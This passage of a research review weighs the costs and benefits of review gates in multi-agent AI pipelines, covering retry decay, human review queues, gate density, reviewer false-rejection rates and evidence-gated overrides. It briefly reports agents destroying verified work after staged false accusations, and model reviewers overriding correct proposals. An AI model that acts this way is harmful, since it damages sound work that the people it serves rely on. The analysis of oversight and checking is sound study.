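The prediction and the success rates follow from Huang's solved shares. The average cost per solved issue rose from $0.70 with a cap of one attempt to $1.32 with a cap of four. If each extra attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, that cost would be the same at every cap. The 30% of issues that never passed took about 58% of all the attempts.

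Allowing four attempts raised the cost per solved issue by about 77% across twelve other combinations of model and agent software, assuming each attempt cost the same. In a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the increase was 24%.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives two more cases with fresh attempts. If each agent's first-attempt success rate applied to every attempt at every issue, the two agents would have solved 86.7% and 79.0% of issues within five attempts. They actually solved 49.5% and 44.1%.

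Yang proposes a second cause, that failed attempts left in the prompt make later ones worse. The evidence is a coding agent that solved 76.1% of issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model fits this result closely if the success rate falls to 11.3% after a failure. But the model has one adjustable number and only one result to match, so a close fit was guaranteed. The same formula gives 11.6% for Huang's data, where attempts started without earlier failures in the prompt. Hard tasks alone could therefore produce a drop of this size, so the comparison doesn't establish that leftover failures do harm, though they may.

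Useful feedback can instead raise p. *FormaTheoria* (2026) uses agents to translate published mathematics into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. When the reviewer rejects a translation, it lists what is wrong, and the translating agent resumes with that list in its prompt. Suppose such feedback raises the approval chance from 0.2 on the first submission to 0.6 on every later one. The average task then needs 2.3 submissions, instead of the 5 it would need if the chance stayed at 0.2. Designers who use the formulas should therefore measure the approval chance separately for each round.

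A few failed runs can use most of the tokens. In one combination of model and agent software in *When Agents Fail* (2026), the top 5% of runs by token use accounted for about 83% of all tokens, and failed attempts accounted for nearly all the token use. This was an extreme case, but average token use exceeded the median in 89 of the paper's 90 combinations of model, software and benchmark. A token budget based on the median run will therefore usually be too low.

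More rounds don't help when the task is flawed. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks for agents that operate computers and caps its loop at five rounds. Most of the tasks still failing after the fifth round had ambiguous instructions or specifications that no revision could satisfy.

### When the gate is a person

A model reviewer can usually start immediately, and a pipeline can run many copies of it, but a person reviews one thing at a time, so submissions wait in a queue.

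Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to this problem. It assumes that work arrives at random times and that a single person or team handles it. Let t be the average time a review takes, u the share of the reviewer's time that reviews fill, and v the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The average wait before a review begins is then

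[u/(1 − u)] × [(1 + v²)/2] × t.

If reviews take 30 minutes on average and v is 1, the wait is 30 minutes when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, two hours at 80%, 4.5 hours at 90% and 9.5 hours at 95%. At 100% or above, the queue grows without limit.

Rejections add to this queue because rejected work returns for another review. Suppose a reviewer can do 16 reviews a day and eight new tasks arrive daily. If every submission passes, the reviewer is busy half the time and the average wait is 30 minutes. If each submission has a 0.8 chance of approval, the eight tasks need ten reviews on average and the wait rises to 50 minutes. At 0.5, they need 16 reviews, the reviewer's full capacity, and the backlog has no stable size.

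Avery Pennarun, the chief executive of Tailscale, similarly argues from experience in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) that each layer of approval multiplies the elapsed time by ten, nearly all of it spent waiting. His example is a 30-minute bug fix that takes five hours once a colleague has to review it and about a week if a design group must approve it first. He says he knows of no theoretical basis for the rule. The queueing formula can account for the first step, since a half-hour review by someone who is busy 90% of the time takes five hours including the wait. But two equally busy reviewers in a row would add five hours each, so the delay would multiply again only if the higher layers were slower or busier.

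Variation in task time also affects waits. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI drafts reduce the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks need long repairs after an error gets past review. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. Waits are shorter with AI only when the team is busier, because the average time saved then matters more than the occasional long repair.

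Their model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so it makes sense to examine only the riskiest. In one calculation, as risky drafts became more common and the queue grew, the error risk at which a draft was worth checking rose from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore passed more doubtful drafts unread.

The best field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company set out to double its output of pull requests, or proposed code changes, with AI. By April 2026, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the average load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

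The share of pull requests with a substantive review, meaning one with a human-written comment, fell from 39% to 21%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. This fits the prediction that overloaded reviewers check less, but reviewers' own choices don't explain the whole fall, because the company also deliberately moved work to automated review and approval.

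Pull requests that got a substantive review took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through substantive review.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge or closure and 22% longer overall. We can learn little about congestion from this comparison, because both kinds faced the same reviewers in the same month. The longer times suggest that AI-written changes needed more attention, although the labels weren't assigned at random and may reflect differences in complexity that size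 doesn't capture.

The study covers one company, which gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools without random assignment. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise as human review declined. This offers some reassurance about quality, but the reversal rate does not capture undiscovered defects or code that has become harder to maintain.

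## Does gate density predict overhead?

The formulas for repeated rejection need an approval probability for every gate, which nobody knows until the pipeline has run. Designers can calculate gate density from the plan alone, so if it predicted overhead, they could compare pipelines before running them. Fei and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that gate density is a "structural predictor" of runaway gate loops, but they based this on one experiment, and another explanation fits its results better.

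### Eight designs on three models

Fei and colleagues wrote each design as a specification and ran them all on the same software, so the tools and tasks stayed fixed while the organisation of the agents changed. They compared the seven historical governments with a single agent. They ran each design on MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. PinchBench has 23 tool-using tasks, such as managing a calendar, drafting an email or summarising data. ClaweBench has 104 longer tasks in 24 categories. A rubric scores each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Every combination of design, model and benchmark ran once.

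Only two designs contain gates. Tang has one returning gate, the Menxia (ρ = 0.17), and US Federal has five terminating gates (ρ = 0.56). Of the ungated designs, Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol pass work along a chain of agents. Edo, which imitates the semi-independent domains of Tokugawa Japan, spreads work across a cluster of parallel agents. In Athens, seven agents with different political leanings vote on proposals.

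The table gives the PinchBench score, steps per task and tokens per task. A step is one execution of a stage, and an agent can make many tool calls within it. This is presumably how the single agent on Gemini used 241,000 tokens in a single step.

| Design | ρ | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | 31.1% / 1.0 / 9k | 21.7% / 1.0 / 4k | 63.8% / 1.0 / 241k |
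| Qin-Han | 0 | 79.5% / 4.0 / 81k | 30.2% / 3.8 / 15k | 65.3% / 4.0 / 253k |
| Soviet | 0 | 61.6% / 4.6 / 90k | 8.7% / 4.8 / 16k | 63.4% / 4.9 / 407k |
| Mongol | 0 | 59.3% / 5.3 / 93k | 67.3% / 3.5 / 17k | 46.3% / 5.1 / 305k |
| Athens | 0 | 68.4% / 3.0 / 45k | 12.9% / 2.0 / 8k | 57.9% / 2.7 / 151k |
| Edo | 0 | 83.7% / 3.0 / 48k | 12.3% / 3.0 / 6k | 87.7% / 3.0 / 216k |
| Tang | 0.17 | 88.2% / 5.9 / 92k | 21.6% / 26.7 / 89k | 27.2% / 5.6 / 235k |
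| US Federal | 0.56 | 43.0% / 6.8 / 123k | 13.0% / 6.7 / 22k | 51.1% / 5.2 / 410k |

On MiniMax, the Tang design scored highest and was the only design in which no task scored zero. It averaged 5.9 steps per task. A proposal that passes on the first attempt takes five steps, and each rejection adds two, so the gate rejected roughly one proposal for every two tasks.

### The loop on Kimi

With Kimi, the same gate rejected proposals up to 15 times in a row. In 18 of the 23 tasks, the run reached its 32-step limit without any approvals. The average task used 89,000 tokens, 4 to 22 times as many as Kimi used in the other designs.

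The 18 stuck tasks account for 576 of the roughly 614 steps, which leaves an average of about 7.6 steps for each of the other five tasks. Those five must have passed after one or two rejections. If every proposal had been equally unlikely to be approved, approvals would have been spread over all 15 attempts, and the tasks that passed would have averaged about 19 steps. Instead, the gate approved five tasks quickly and never approved the other 18, so a larger budget would probably have led to more rejections.

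The loop wasted tokens but may have had little effect on the score. Kimi scored zero on 18 tasks when it worked alone, with no gate, and on 16 to 21 tasks in five of the six other multi-agent designs. Something kept it from completing most of PinchBench however the agents were organised. Yet Kimi was the best of the three models on the longer ClaweBench tasks, and its 49.5% score there in the Tang design was close to its scores in the other designs, so the gate must have approved many of its proposals.

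Fei and colleagues attribute the loop to the model's difficulty in meeting the gate's criteria, which is consistent with the record. But the reviewer also ran on Kimi, so switching models changed both the worker and the reviewer. The results therefore don't show whether the proposals were bad or the gate was too strict.

### Testing the predictor

Gate density can't explain why the loop arose on Kimi but not on MiniMax, because both ran the same design. Compared with a single agent, the Tang design used about 22 times as many tokens on Kimi, 10 times as many on MiniMax and slightly fewer on Gemini. Density is computed from the plan, so it predicts the same overhead for all three models. Fei and colleagues say the severity of the risk depends on how density interacts with the model's ability to follow instructions, but two gated designs are too few to estimate that interaction.

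Of the two gated designs, only Tang looped, although US Federal has more than three times its gate density. US Federal could not loop because a rejection at one of its gates ends the task. Fei and colleagues give this explanation, which attributes the loop to the rejection rule.

The overhead results give somewhat more support to gate density as a predictor. The two gated designs took the most steps on all three models. Token use fits the pattern less well. On Gemini, Tang used fewer tokens than any of the three ungated chains, and US Federal used about as many as the Soviet chain. On MiniMax, Tang used about as many tokens as the ungated Mongol chain.

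Across the eight designs, the correlation between gate density and tokens per task is 0.63 on MiniMax, 0.29 on Kimi and 0.53 on Gemini, but six of the designs have a density of zero, so the result depends heavily on US Federal. The number of steps a design took correlates with tokens at 0.98 on MiniMax, above 0.99 on Kimi and 0.56 on Gemini, although one runaway design strongly influences the Kimi figure. On MiniMax, US Federal used about 18,000 tokens per step, and the ungated multi-agent designs used between 15,000 and 20,000. Its gates used no more tokens than other stages, so its overhead came from having more stages.

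The experiment has only two gated designs, so any property that differs between them predicts overhead as well as gate density does. US Federal has nine stages and Tang has six. Tang's ministries work in parallel, which changes how much work a single step contains. The designs also differ in the number of gates and in what happens after a rejection, and the experiment never varies one of these properties while holding the others constant.

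Density also doesn't count checks made outside the stages. Qin-Han and Edo each have an observer agent that reads the record after every step and can issue a warning or force a decision. Athens has its vote, plus an auditor that starts work when the executing agent raises a dispute. All three designs count as zero. Edo came within five points of Tang on MiniMax with about half the tokens and had the best score on Gemini, so some of the good results with the lowest token use came from designs with a check that ρ doesn't count.

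Fei and colleagues also claim that the gated designs are the most sensitive to the choice of model, but the claim is inconsistent with their own scores. Across the three models, Edo's score varied by 75 points, Tang's by 67, and US Federal's by 38, which was less than any other design's except Mongol's.

Some bad results had causes other than gate loops. Tang scored only 27.2% on Gemini, with 15 tasks at zero, but it averaged just 5.6 steps per task. Over 23 tasks, that is about 14 steps above the minimum in total, and one task that ran to the ceiling would have added 27. Unless many other runs ended early, no task looped. Some other weakness of the design, or of the model in those roles, must explain the score.

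These comparisons all rest on single runs. For a score near 50% on 23 tasks that mostly earn either full marks or zero, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way. The Kimi loop is far too large to be noise, but many of the smaller gaps between designs could be noise.

### What the terminating gates did

US Federal scored 43.0% on MiniMax, while the other multi-agent designs scored between 59% and 88%. Twelve of its tasks scored zero, which Fei and colleagues attribute to gates that rejected a proposal and ended the task. The gates need not have been very strict, since five independent gates that each reject 14% of what reaches them would together stop about 12 of 23 tasks.

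The 11 surviving tasks averaged 90%. Tasks that scored above zero in the other designs averaged between 85% and 94%, so the five gates did not make up for the lost tasks by visibly improving the rest.

The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On ClaweBench, US Federal had the lowest score with MiniMax (37.9%) and Gemini (15.7%), but with Kimi it ranked third of eight at 51.5%, ahead of the single agent's 47.3%. Several terminating gates in a row lowered scores in most comparisons, most clearly with MiniMax on the short tasks.

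Rejection usually adds steps, but terminating gates also reduce them by ending rejected tasks early. A task that clears every gate in US Federal should take eight steps, but the averages were 6.8, 6.7 and 5.2 because some tasks were rejected before the end. A stricter terminating gate therefore lowers the average number of steps, but the pipeline completes fewer tasks.

### Number of gates or share of stages?

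It is easier to defend the narrower claim that more returning gates give a task more places to get stuck. If each gate has an independent 10% chance of being impossible for the worker to satisfy on a given task, one gate stalls 10% of tasks and five stall 41%.

But this risk depends on the number of gates, not on their share of the stages. Adding six ungated stages to the Tang design would halve its density to 0.08 without changing the Menxia loop. Once a task is stuck at one gate, the later gates add no overhead because the task never reaches them.

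The rule for ending a loop also affects overhead. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check on an agent's write actions that allows two revisions and then lets the next proposal through unchecked. Under that rule, the longest possible Tang run would take eight steps instead of 32, with gate density unchanged at 0.17.

### Changing only the checking

Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of checks. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) measures a pipeline that turns customer reviews into business advice, with and without an evaluation agent that drives a refinement loop. The pipeline used about 30,000 tokens without the evaluation agent. With it, the full pipeline used 114,000, and a version that lacked another agent used 72,000. Adding the evaluation agent therefore multiplied token use by about 3.8 in the full pipeline and 2.4 in the reduced one.

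*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) varied how often a checker examined a coding agent's steps. At each check, the agent proposes several actions and a model picks the best one before any action is executed. Nothing goes back for revision, so no loop can start.

They derive a cost formula for this arrangement. One of their worked cases has three candidate actions per check, input that costs four times as much as output over a whole run, and cached input at a fifth of the normal price. If the checks don't change the length of the run, and deciding which steps to check costs nothing, the total cost relative to an unchecked run comes to

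1 + 1.92c,

where c is the share of steps that the agent has checked. Checking 5% of steps adds about 10% to the cost, and checking all of them nearly triples it.

The measured costs rose with c too. On 500 software issues, the model MiniMax M2.7 cost 3.35 times as much when it checked its own actions at every step, even though its runs became 17% shorter. A small model that called for checks on only 3.4% of steps raised the cost by 9%. (Zou and colleagues count the small model as free because it runs locally.)

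Checking more steps did not lead to more solved issues. The unchecked agent solved 75.5%, the agent that checked every step 75.3%, and the selective version 77.2%. On a subset of 202 issues with more variable outcomes, the agent solved the most issues (72.3%) when one version of the small checker examined fewer than 1% of steps, and the fewest (67.2%) when it examined all of them. The share of steps checked does predict overhead when the agent, the tasks and the kind of check all stay the same, a condition that Fei and colleagues' designs don't meet.

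### Overhead by coordination structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that looks at how agents communicate instead of counting gates. It compares a single agent with four multi-agent structures. In the independent structure, three agents work separately and a final stage joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised structure, three agents debate over three rounds. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their results, for up to five rounds. The hybrid structure adds direct messages between agents to the centralised structure.

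In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) summarised an earlier version of the study for Google Research. That version covered 180 configurations. The current one covers 260, on six benchmarks, and some of the earlier results have weakened. The models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the current frontier.

| Structure | Extra turns | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
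|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0% | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 58% | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 263% | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 285% | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 515% | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The relative failure rates in the fourth column are derived from the average success rates. The overhead figures exactly match the turn counts (for example, 27.7 turns for the centralised structure against 7.2 for the single agent), so they measure extra turns. The paper sometimes describes them as token budgets, but it also reports that all the systems had the same total number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial.

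The independent structure took 11.4 turns and the decentralised one took 26.1, although both use three agents. How agents exchange and check work evidently affects overhead more than the number of agents does. But no two structures in the study differ only by one gate, so the results can't show how much overhead each gate adds.

The amplification figures, 17-fold without a central checker and about fourfold with one, measure extra work caused by coordination failures rather than wrong answers, so they support checking less strongly than they seem to. Kim and colleagues estimate them from the tokens in the execution records. They put the amplification of the task failure rate at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates imply even less for the three structures with some form of checking.

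In their regression, neither trace-level amplification (p = 0.66) nor overhead (p = 0.61) had a significant direct effect on performance. A penalty for overhead on tasks with many tools was highly significant in an analysis of the original four benchmarks, but not with six (p = 0.21). Like Fei and colleagues' test of density, the regression relies on little variation. Each structure has one value for overhead and one for amplification, used for every benchmark, so any other difference between a hybrid and a centralised system is confounded with them.

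Factual errors fell by an average of 23% in the structures where agents verified each other's work, though the share of tasks solved barely changed. The most robust result is that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks alone, adding agents helps little or makes results worse.

### Is there an optimal density?

Fei and colleagues conjecture that each combination of model and task type has an optimal gate density, and that the optimum falls as tasks become more complex. They base this on ClaweBench, where the ungated chains did relatively well and Tang dropped from first place on MiniMax to the middle. But Edo, which has no gates, dropped from second place to sixth of eight, so gate density alone can't explain the change in ranking.

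There is also a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out how often to check a chain of n steps when each step goes wrong with probability ε. After every k steps, a perfect checker examines the segment at a price of c model calls, and the agent redoes the whole segment if it contains an error. The expected cost is

(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k).

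Placing gates further apart reduces the number of checks but lengthens the segment that must be redone after an error. When errors are rare, the best interval is close to √(c/ε) steps, where c is the number of calls per check and ε is the error rate per step. If each check takes one call, the exact formula gives an interval of 9.5 steps at an error rate of 1% and 2.6 steps at 10%. Gate density, measured as checks divided by all calls, rises from roughly 0.10 to 0.28. If complex tasks produce more errors per step, they need more gates.

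Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model made an error in 4.9% of steps. If each check counts as one call, the formula gives an expected total of 33.6 calls for checking every step, 24.4 for checking every four steps and 37.9 for checking once at the end. In the test, checking every four steps used the fewest calls, at 24.2. When they counted each check as 4 calls and then 16, the best interval rose to 8 and then 16 steps, as the formula predicted.

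Their checker was a program that made no mistakes. A model reviewer may reject more sound work as tasks become harder, and then each additional gate does more harm. Fei and colleagues' conjecture could still be right where false rejections grow faster than real errors, but nobody has measured which grows faster.

An experiment on gate density would have to hold the check constant. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) comes fairly close. In its four-agent pipeline, 60.7% of errors survived with no gate, 58.4% with a deterministic gate at the end, and 16.2% with the same gate after every handoff. The paper attributes the difference to the timing of the checks, but the number of gates also changed, and only the gates between agents could pass a correction to a later agent.

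A fuller test could use a pipeline of five working stages, each followed by a review. Between zero and five of the reviews would act as gates, and the pipeline would record but ignore the verdicts of the rest. A clean run would then have the same number of stages and model calls however many reviews were gates. Each version would run several times per task, with returning gates and with terminating ones, and with different worker models but the same reviewer model. A few versions would need extra ungated stages, because otherwise density would rise with the number of gates. Density would be a useful predictor if adding it improved a forecast of token use that already included the number of gates, their approval chances and the rejection rule.

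A much cheaper first experiment would be to rerun the US Federal design with gates that return rejected work for revision. If each gate on MiniMax approves 86% of proposals, as the 12 lost tasks suggest, the formulas for repeated rejection predict about 5.8 checks per task when a rejection sends work back one stage and 8.0 when it sends work back to the start, compared with a minimum of five. That would be modest overhead for the densest design in the experiment. On Kimi, if the first gate behaved as the Menxia gate did, most tasks would use up all 32 steps there and never reach the other four gates.

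## When does a reviewer improve the work enough to justify its cost?

A reviewer improves results only if it repairs more failed drafts than it breaks sound ones. Suppose a share s of drafts is sound, and review repairs a fraction q of the failed drafts and breaks a fraction d of the sound ones. The share of sound work then changes by

(1 − s)q − sd,

which is positive only when

s < q/(q + d).

Review helps less as the writer improves, because there are fewer wrong drafts to fix and more correct ones to break. Suppose review fixes half of the wrong drafts (q = 0.5) and breaks 5% of the correct ones (d = 0.05). If the writer gets half its drafts right, review raises accuracy by 22.5 percentage points. If the writer gets 95% right, the same review lowers accuracy by about two points.

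### The same two models in both orders

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both the improvement from review and its cost on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the latter run through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Newer models have since overtaken both. Each model wrote drafts alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a complete program, so the study tested review by rewriting rather than a gate.

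| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Repairs | Regressions | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.190 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.312 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.443 | 112 s |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.226 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.389 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.382 | 118 s |

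Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failed drafts and broke 5 of its 83 correct ones. At those rates, review increases the number of problems solved for any writer that solves less than 93% alone. Codex solved 72% alone.

When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, 106 programs already worked and only ten failed. Codex repaired three of the failures and broke 13 of the working programs. Even if it had repaired all ten, the pair would have solved three fewer problems than Claude alone. The loss is less certain than the gain because it is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold after correction for multiple comparisons.

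Xiang and colleagues also read some of the cases. In one regression, Codex replaced a working sorted list with a different data structure, and the new version failed the hidden tests. Helpful reviews tended to fix one small part of a draft, while harmful ones tended to discard a working design, but this is an impression from examples because nobody counted the rewrites. Some repairs were trivial, such as one in which Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program.

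*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, so a checker from another model family often helps more than self-checking. This may be one reason why Claude did better on Codex's drafts than Codex did. But Codex's reviews made Claude's work worse, so using a different model family doesn't make up for a reviewer that is weaker than the writer.

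### The price of one more solved problem

Having Claude review Codex's drafts cost an extra 25 cents per task, or about $29 over the 116 tasks. It solved 21 more tasks, at about $1.40 each. Having Codex review its own drafts solved 15 more, at about $0.95 each. Either price could be well worth paying if the alternative is an hour of a programmer's time.

Claude alone, however, cost about half as much per task as Codex with Claude as reviewer and took 26 seconds less. It solved 106 problems, against 104 for the pair, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Compared with Codex alone, Claude alone solved 23 more problems for less than four cents more per task, or about 18 cents per additional problem solved.

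A reviewed pipeline should therefore be compared with the best single call available, which may be a call to the reviewer's model. Zettl and Gosmar's all-Opus pipeline solved no more tasks than one Opus call, but its writer was already right about 90% of the time on the harder tasks. Review makes more sense when the writer can't be changed, for example because the drafts come from outside contributors.

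These figures describe a single pass, so they don't show what a second or third would do. If q and d stayed the same in every pass, repeated review would move the share of working programs towards q/(q + d) from any starting point. That would be 93% for Claude reviewing Codex's drafts and 71% for Codex reviewing Claude's. In practice, q would probably fall from pass to pass, as success rates do with retries.

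### How often do reviewers reject sound work?

A gate that only returns a verdict can cause a regression only by rejecting correct work. The repair and regression rates therefore depend partly on the reviewer's error rates, which several studies measured in 2026.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and buggy versions of short Python programs. On average, the models rejected 42% of the correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 61% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. Nearly half of the stated reasons were claims of faulty logic, often without an example showing the fault. Another 14% were based on requirements that were not in the task.

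Those rates are probably too high. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six current models. With the original programs and scoring, the models rejected 15% and 20% of the supposedly correct programs under the two prompts. Farrag then checked the labels and found that many of the rejections counted as false were right. In one benchmark, the released code defined its tests but never ran them. Even among 424 programs that had passed a first check, 79 were defective.

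With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of buggy programs. The rejection rates may be slightly low, because the search for mislabelled programs concentrated on those a reviewer had rejected.

When the writer is good, a large share of a reviewer's rejections can be wrong even if its error rates are low. At the corrected rates, Farrag calculates that 12% of rejections are of sound code if 30% of submissions are defective, and 35% are if 10% of submissions are defective. By the same arithmetic, the share would be about 75% for the same reviewer if only 2% of submissions were defective.

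The cost of each caught defect also rises as defects become rarer. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), the reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests, and 270 reviews cost $23.30 with Claude Opus 5.5, $8.77 with Sonnet 5.5 and $1.23 with Haiku 5.5. An Opus review cost about 8.6 cents. If the reviewer catches every defect, each catch costs about 86 cents when one patch in ten is defective and $4.31 when one in fifty is. These figures exclude spending on revisions and false alarms.

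### Harder material and thinner evidence

Reviewers' error rates vary much more on code other than short, self-contained functions. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware modules, one correct and one buggy, written in the circuit-design language Verilog. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for the much older GPT-4.1. Reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, objected to legal constructs, or invented timing and style requirements.

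Putting the reason before the verdict in the output format removed many of these errors and raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for three models that normally give short answers. An instruction to trace the logic step by step did not help if the verdict still came first, but the two changes together added 11 to 16 points. This may be why explanations did not reduce false rejections in the experiments by Jin and Chen and Farrag, where the prompt asked for the verdict first.

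Asking the same model several times did not help. Mahmud collected five votes per module from each of three models, and each model's five votes were identical for 93–94% of modules. This supports the earlier assumption that gates running on the same model aren't independent.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports the most discouraging results. Ten models reviewed matched pairs of implementations written by coding agents, one correct and one based on a false assumption. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. No model judged both implementations correctly in more than 19% of the pairs. Since the reviewers included some of the strongest models available, they probably failed because they lacked information that could expose the false assumption.

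In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of information more directly by varying what the same reviewers saw about submissions from a coding agent running GPT-5.4. When one reviewer, GPT-4.1, received an organised but unchecked summary of the changes and possible omissions, it caught 69% of defective submissions but rejected 62% of acceptable ones. When it also received the results of the benchmark's official tests, it judged all 122 submissions correctly.

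A pipeline rarely has tests that good, and one that did could use them as a deterministic gate. Guo and colleagues therefore built a version that generates its own tests and sends unresolved cases to a small open model. It caught 76% of defective submissions but also rejected 66% of acceptable ones, so a rejection was weak evidence of a defect. The small model caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. The generated tests were more reliable for rejecting work than for accepting it. Work that failed one was defective 82% of the time, while work that passed was acceptable only 30% of the time.

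Each of these studies scores one decision on one version of the work. In a reviewer loop, the reviewer judges a new version each round, often with its own earlier critique in the prompt. A false-rejection rate of 6% on the first submission could be higher or lower on the third, and these experiments can't show which.

### What a false rejection does to sound work

Farrag also ran the fixes that reviewers proposed. When reviewers wrongly rejected a correct program, 29% of their fixes broke it or did not run. When they correctly rejected a buggy one, 93% of their fixes passed the tests, or 85% on the strictest test suites. A pipeline that applied every fix would repair about 84% of buggy programs and break about 1.7% of correct ones. By the formula above, it would gain from review as long as the writer was right less than about 98% of the time.

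That figure is optimistic because most of the buggy programs contained planted faults in short functions. The mistakes that remain in a strong model's work are harder to find and repair, as Claude's ten failures suggest. Mahmud compared real bugs from model-written code with artificial ones on the same 42 hardware designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

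In many pipelines, the worker makes the revision and can ignore a mistaken critique, as it mostly did in Tanveer's experiment. Workers accepted false criticism more often in some of the experiments in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let agents finish a task correctly, or gave them finished work, and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents had evidence that the work was sound but no way to check the accusation. Across 14 models, the agents damaged sound work in 12.5% to 60% of runs.

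These were staged accusations, not verdicts from a review gate. A worker can often test a reviewer's objection to a program, so the rates in a real loop may well be lower. The remedy could still carry over. Mao and colleagues told agents to present new, checkable evidence before reversing or deleting verified work, and the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13% for the two models tested.

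### Requiring evidence from the reviewer

A pipeline can also place the burden of proof on the reviewer. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared a reviewer that could replace any decision with one that first had to prove the decision broke a rule. The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

In the first set of 96 tasks, the agent had to choose one of seven policies. Among those that respected a limit protecting one party, it had to pick the one with the lowest total loss to everyone. For each task, Ali gave the reviewer three kinds of proposal: the best choice, one that broke the limit, and one that respected the limit but was not the best choice.

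When reviewers could override proposals freely, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones. An evidence gate instead required the reviewer to record the violation and a replacement that satisfied the limit, and a program checked that record against the task data. A correct proposal contains no violation to prove, so the gate protected all 96. It still allowed the repairs that replaced a violating proposal with the best choice.

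The same restriction blocks useful changes. A proposal that obeys the rules but could be better also contains no violation, so the reviewer can't improve it. This cost little in the policy tasks, where free reviewers rarely found the best choice anyway. In a second set of tasks, which involved choosing a portfolio of public projects, they found it often:

| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals protected (of 96) | Improvements blocked (of 96) | Break-even share |
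|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | 85 | 2 | 2% |
| Policies, Mistral | 85 | 6 | 7% |
| Portfolios, Qwen | 57 | 49 | 46% |
| Portfolios, Mistral | 39 | 84 | 68% |

The last column is the share of rule-abiding proposals that must already be the best choice for the gate to outperform free override. With Mistral on the portfolio tasks, that share is more than two thirds. The calculation treats missing an improvement as equally bad as replacing a proposal that was already the best choice. If breaking a rule is much worse than missing the best option, the gate becomes more attractive, since it also stops the reviewer from introducing violations.

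A simpler safeguard would be to tell the reviewer that it may leave the work alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest a prompt of this kind for future work, and Ali tried one that let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. With that prompt, Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also every proposal it could have improved and 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. The wording changed what the models did but didn't reliably protect sound work. Each reviewer had only one pass, so the results don't show whether either rule would improve decisions over several rounds.

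### A critic for the reviewer

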